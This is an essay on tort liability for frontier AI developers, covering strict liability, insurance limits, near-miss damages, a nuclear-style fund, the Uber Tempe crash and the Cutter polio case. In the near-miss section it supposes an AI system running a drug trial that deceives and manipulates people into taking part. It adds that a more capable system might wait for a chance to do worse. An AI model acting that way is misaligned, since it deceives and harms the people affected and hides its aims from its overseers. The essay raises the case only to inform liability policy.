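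American law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants courts to add training and deploying frontier models to this category. Judges, not juries, would decide whether they belong there. The traditional test covers activities that are uncommon and remain dangerous even when people are careful. Few companies build frontier models, but hundreds of millions of people use them, mostly for harmless purposes. The comparison with dynamite is more convincing for a model that can break into well-protected computers than for one that misstates a refund policy.

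A liability rule can also be strict in name only. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how American product liability began as strict but drifted back towards negligence for design faults and missing warnings. Claimants who allege a design fault often have to show that the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen another design. A legislature that wants people harmed by AI to receive compensation without proving fault would have to say so clearly.

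Negligence law could still be used more than it is now. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force, because courts can use them as evidence of what is reasonable. Their main example is guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which suggests that developers prepare a plan to stop developing or deploying a system that poses unacceptable risk. They conclude that many developers lack such a plan and are probably breaching their duty of care. Some developers have since published conditions for halting. Where a developer has no plan, a claimant would also have to show that one would have prevented the injury.

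Kierans and colleagues would extend the duty of care to training as well as release. Before training, a developer would write down the abilities it expected the model to have. It would then record any unexpected abilities, pause to assess them and explain how it had weighed the risks. These records would help courts determine who caused an injury, which is already difficult in hospitals when a doctor has relied on AI advice.

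According to the paper, documentation will protect careful developers from lawsuits. But claimants could also use the records against a developer, so its lawyers may want staff to write less down. Strict liability weakens this incentive to limit records, because the developer owes compensation whether or not they show it was careful.

### When the damage exceeds what the company is worth

Negligence and strict liability both deter too little when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) summarises the economist Steven Shavell's explanation that people who can't pay in full will ignore any liability beyond what they own.

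Take a launch with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The developer is worth $200 billion, and a $5 billion precaution would remove the risk.

expected harm to society: 0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion

expected loss to the developer: 0.01 × $200 billion = $2 billion

The precaution is worthwhile for society because it costs $5 billion and avoids $10 billion of expected harm. But it would save the developer only $2 billion, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. Changing from negligence to strict liability makes no difference, because a court can't collect more than $200 billion under either rule. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $500 billion to lose.

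Anthropic passed that level in November 2026, when the stock market valued it at over $2 trillion. But most of such a company's value rests on investors' hopes of future profits, and that value could vanish after a trillion-dollar accident. Smaller developers also have much less to lose.

In 2024, Trout treated insolvency as a major reason for compulsory insurance, but had changed position by 2025. In the later paper, Trout guessed that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash for accidents. Trout now thinks competition and overconfidence distort decisions more than insolvency does. That may be right for a $20 billion accident, but it doesn't solve the problem of a $1 trillion one.

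Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay now for a possible future loss, and a developer that reduces the risk can expect to pay less. It also requires an insurer, a more cautious company, to accept the risk, which helps when a developer is sincerely over-optimistic. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil suggests that a regulator could decide how much cover a model needs instead of only allowing or forbidding it. In a February 2026 talk at Harvard College, he still favoured requirements that increase with a model's dangerous abilities (Harvard College, 2026).

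But insurers can't cover the trillion-dollar case. In 2024 Weil put the limit of existing policies at about $10 billion, and Trout thinks a single company could get at most $20 billion in coverage. Even a $20 billion policy would raise the total at stake only from $200 billion to $220 billion. The precaution would then save the developer $2.2 billion, less than half of what it costs.

Insurance is more promising for accidents that cost a few billion dollars. Trout would require only frontier developers to buy it, each with at least about $2 billion of cover for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. They couldn't use insurers they owned, which would have little reason to question them. Private insurers probably wouldn't offer much more than $500 million, so the developers would have to form a joint insurer, or the government would force the insurance industry to create one. A single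 specialist insurer could also afford to fund safety research, since no competitor could copy the results and undercut its prices. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which might gain from such a law, though it did not fund the research.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for risking harms too large to insure when a smaller accident reveals that they took such a risk. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The harm is limited, but the system has deceived people in a way nobody intended, and a more capable one might have waited for a chance to do something far worse. Weil would make the company compensate the victims and pay punitive damages for the uninsurable risk.

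In the trillion-dollar example, the developer could never pay $800 billion of the harm, so it ignores an expected loss of $8 billion. Suppose the same fault also has a 20% chance of causing a near miss. To make the developer count the missing $8 billion, a court would have to charge

$8 billion ÷ 0.2 = $40 billion

for the near miss. The developer can afford that. Its total expected cost rises to $10 billion, and it buys the precaution. But if a near miss has only a 2% chance, the charge would have to be $400 billion, twice what the company is worth, and the method fails. Weil accepts this limit. He calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. If there are only ten, they probably won't deter the worst risks.

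Developers might also prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and would therefore charge developers most when the steps that prevent the small harm would also prevent the large one. The scheme also needs compulsory reporting, because developers would have a strong motive to hide near misses.

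Juries would have to estimate how likely the worse outcome had been. Weil told AXRP that rough estimates are good enough if they aren't consistently too high or too low. Hindsight might push them too high, as it did in the experiment on heart operations. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a fixed formula that counts an accident's warning signs. It would leave juries less discretion, but Weil considers it fairly arbitrary.

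American limits on punitive damages are an even bigger obstacle, as Weil acknowledges. The Supreme Court added another limit in 2007, when it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Weil's proposal comes close to using them that way.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil disagrees with three scholars who would use lawsuits mainly to fill gaps until regulators act. His best argument is that courts and legislators don't need to know which precautions work, because developers who expect to pay for harm will look for effective ones. For catastrophes with few near misses, however, his arithmetic suggests that governments will also need rules that apply before release.

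### A fund on the nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with a similar problem in American nuclear power. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes its three layers of coverage. Traditional insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that nuclear liability rules direct all claims to the reactor's operator and don't require proof of fault, so victims don't have to work out which supplier made a faulty part.

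The shared layer gives operators a reason to watch one another. The industry set up its own inspection body, and when one utility ignored its warnings, the body sent them to the utility's board and regulator. According to Trout, the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs as a result. If five AI developers shared a $13 billion layer equally, each would owe $2.6 billion after a disaster at any one of them. But the developer that caused the disaster would pay only a fifth of the total, so it would have less incentive to prevent one than if it had to pay alone.

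A fund that charges everyone at the same rate is weaker still. Trout's example is the American oil-spill fund, whose main income is a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. Trout considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

Deciding when an AI fund should pay would also be harder. A reactor accident releases measurable radiation, but a model-assisted attack may look like any other attack. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

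The nuclear law also caps liability. Kierans and colleagues want a similar cap for AI developers that obtain federal safety certification, to reward good practice. A low cap would recreate the insolvency problem. If the developer in the trillion-dollar example owed at most $50 billion, its expected loss would fall from $2 billion to $500 million. Trout would avoid this by setting the cap well above what a developer could pay and requiring insurance.

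Weil argues that a liability cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. He also blames the nuclear cap and the accompanying regulations for nearly stopping the industry's growth, while *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits the insurance scheme with helping the industry grow. The dates favour the second view of the cap itself, because American utilities ordered nearly all of today's reactors after the 1957 Act and before Congress strengthened regulation in 1974.

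A public backstop pays the victims of a disaster, but it encourages precautions only if the government charges developers for it according to their risk. Trout supports such a charge for disasters that private insurers can't cover. For the trillion-dollar launch, the charge would be 1% of the uncovered $800 billion, or $8 billion. Removing the risk would cost the developer $5 billion, and the table shows how much it would save by doing so under each rule.

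| Rule | Saving to the developer | Does it buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence or strict liability alone | $2 billion | No |
| Strict liability capped at $50 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| Strict liability and $20 billion of insurance | $2.2 billion | No |
| Strict liability and a fund with a flat levy | $2 billion | No |
| Strict liability and near-miss damages, with a 20% chance of a near miss | $10 billion | Yes |
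| Strict liability and public cover priced by risk | $10 billion | Yes |

Public cover works this well only if officials know that the risk is 1% and notice when the developer removes it. In practice the charge would be imprecise, but it could still make a developer with poor safeguards pay more than one with good safeguards.

### When paying for everything is too much

The opposite danger is that a developer that must pay for all the harm but collects only a small part of the benefit may withhold a model that would leave society better off. Suppose a model would bring society $10 billion in benefits and cause $3 billion in expected harm, for a net gain of $7 billion. If the developer would keep only $1 billion of the benefits but had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to lose $2 billion by releasing the model.

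Weil replies that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, customers should be willing to pay more for it. That works when customers receive most of the benefits, but not when a researcher uses a cheap subscription to find a treatment that other companies copy, or when a developer gives its model away. The reply also assumes that the damages are accurate. If juries overestimate the harm, a developer may withhold a good model even when its customers would pay a fair price.

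Governments could respond by lowering the developer's liability or by rewarding it for the model's wider benefits. In the example, the developer would launch if public funds covered a little over $2 billion of the harm. But lowering liability would also help developers whose models have few wider benefits. A subsidy or prize for useful discoveries leaves liability unchanged, so it is the better remedy when officials can identify the benefits. Often they can't, because many benefits emerge years later and in other industries.

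AXRP quotes Weil on a bet that looks good to a developer but bad for the world, with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity. At $10 million per life, the extinction risk costs people alive today an expected $80 billion, compared with an expected profit of $50 billion. The bet is bad on those figures, but it would be good if the public also gained more than $30 billion. Damages based only on the harm don't account for that public benefit.

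Strict rules in one country may also lead developers to move to another. Weil notes that they would still be liable for injuries in the stricter country, but its courts may struggle to collect from a company with few assets there.

### What users can fairly be charged with

Users cause some of the harm. When an AI agent acts with little supervision, it may seem that nobody can be held accountable, which Clatterbuck and colleagues call a "responsibility gap". A common answer is that responsibility should lie with whoever actually has control. A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a good test of that answer.

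A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over in an emergency. Federal investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash.

Uber controlled almost everything else. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber hadn't designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's software was driving, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the accident with its braking system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

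Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. In 2019 prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

Vasquez had the last chance to prevent the death, so there was some reason to blame her. But Uber had more control over how dangerous the tests were, including whether one person's lapse would be enough to kill someone. If responsibility follows control, both were responsible. Only Vasquez was prosecuted, though Uber, which could afford to pay and could make the next car safer, reached a settlement. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for the failure of a system they only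 partly control.

The same thing could happen to an employee who has to approve hundreds of an AI agent's actions a day. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that the user's share of fault should depend on whether the circumstances allowed meaningful human judgement. An employee who has ten seconds for each approval and can't see what the agent is about to do has little real control. Users may fairly be held responsible for deliberate misuse, removing safeguards, ignoring a clear warning, or giving an agent access to a bank account when the job didn't require it. They shouldn't have to pay for hidden faults that only the developer could have found. *Acting with AI* accepts that strict liability serves victims better when there is no usable record of the interaction.

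Even a fair division of fault can leave victims with very little. Suppose a court finds the pension thief 90% at fault and the developer 10%. In some American states, the pensioners could collect everything from the developer, which could then try to recover 90% from the thief. In others, they could collect only 10% from the developer. If the thief has disappeared, the developer bears the whole loss under the first rule, while the pensioners bear 90% of it under the second.

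Juries may adjust their view of the facts to avoid an outcome they dislike. In some states, a victim who bears more than half of the fault gets nothing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a study by Best and Donohue that found juries in these states were less likely than juries in states without this rule to put a victim's fault above 50%. This may be because fewer victims with weak cases go to trial in states with the rule, but it is also what we would expect if some jurors first decide who should be paid and then assign the blame to match.

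### The polio vaccine that was worth releasing

In April 1955, the United States licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. Some batches made by Cutter Laboratories contained live virus, and within weeks children who had received them were becoming paralysed. These batches caused about 40,000 mild cases of polio, paralysed about 200 people and killed ten.

The families of two paralysed children sued Cutter, the vaccine's maker. In 1958 a jury found that Cutter had not been negligent, because it had made the vaccine with the knowledge available at the time. But the jury found that the company had broken an implied promise that its product was safe to use, and awarded the families $147,300. An appeal court upheld the verdict in 1960.

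A pioneer can be right to release a product and still owe compensation to the people it hurts. Releasing a polio vaccine was clearly justified, as American cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to fewer than 1,000 in 1962. But the children paralysed by Cutter's vaccine hadn't agreed to be harmed for the sake of that success, and they needed the money just as much as they would have if the company had been careless.

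The physician Paul Offit argues in *The Cutter Incident* (2005) that liability without fault later helped drive many companies out of the vaccine business. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a programme that compensates families without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The programme is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it protects against, so everyone who benefits from vaccination shares the cost. The tax doesn't rise for a careless manufacturer, so the programme relies on regulators to keep vaccines safe.

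AI developers fit such a programme less well, because regulators don't yet test their models as strictly as vaccines, and the harms are much harder to trace. But the Cutter jury's distinction between blame and payment still applies. Whether a developer deserves blame depends on what it knew, what it could have learned and whether the risk was justified, while whether it should pay depends on who can prevent the next accident, who took the profits and who could bear the loss. A developer may therefore owe a lot after a justified launch, or nothing after a reckless one if nobody is hurt. Paying doesn't excuse a reckless launch, since money can't compensate the dead. If victims could receive compensation without proving fault, a jury would have less reason to call a careful developer negligent just to help an injured child.
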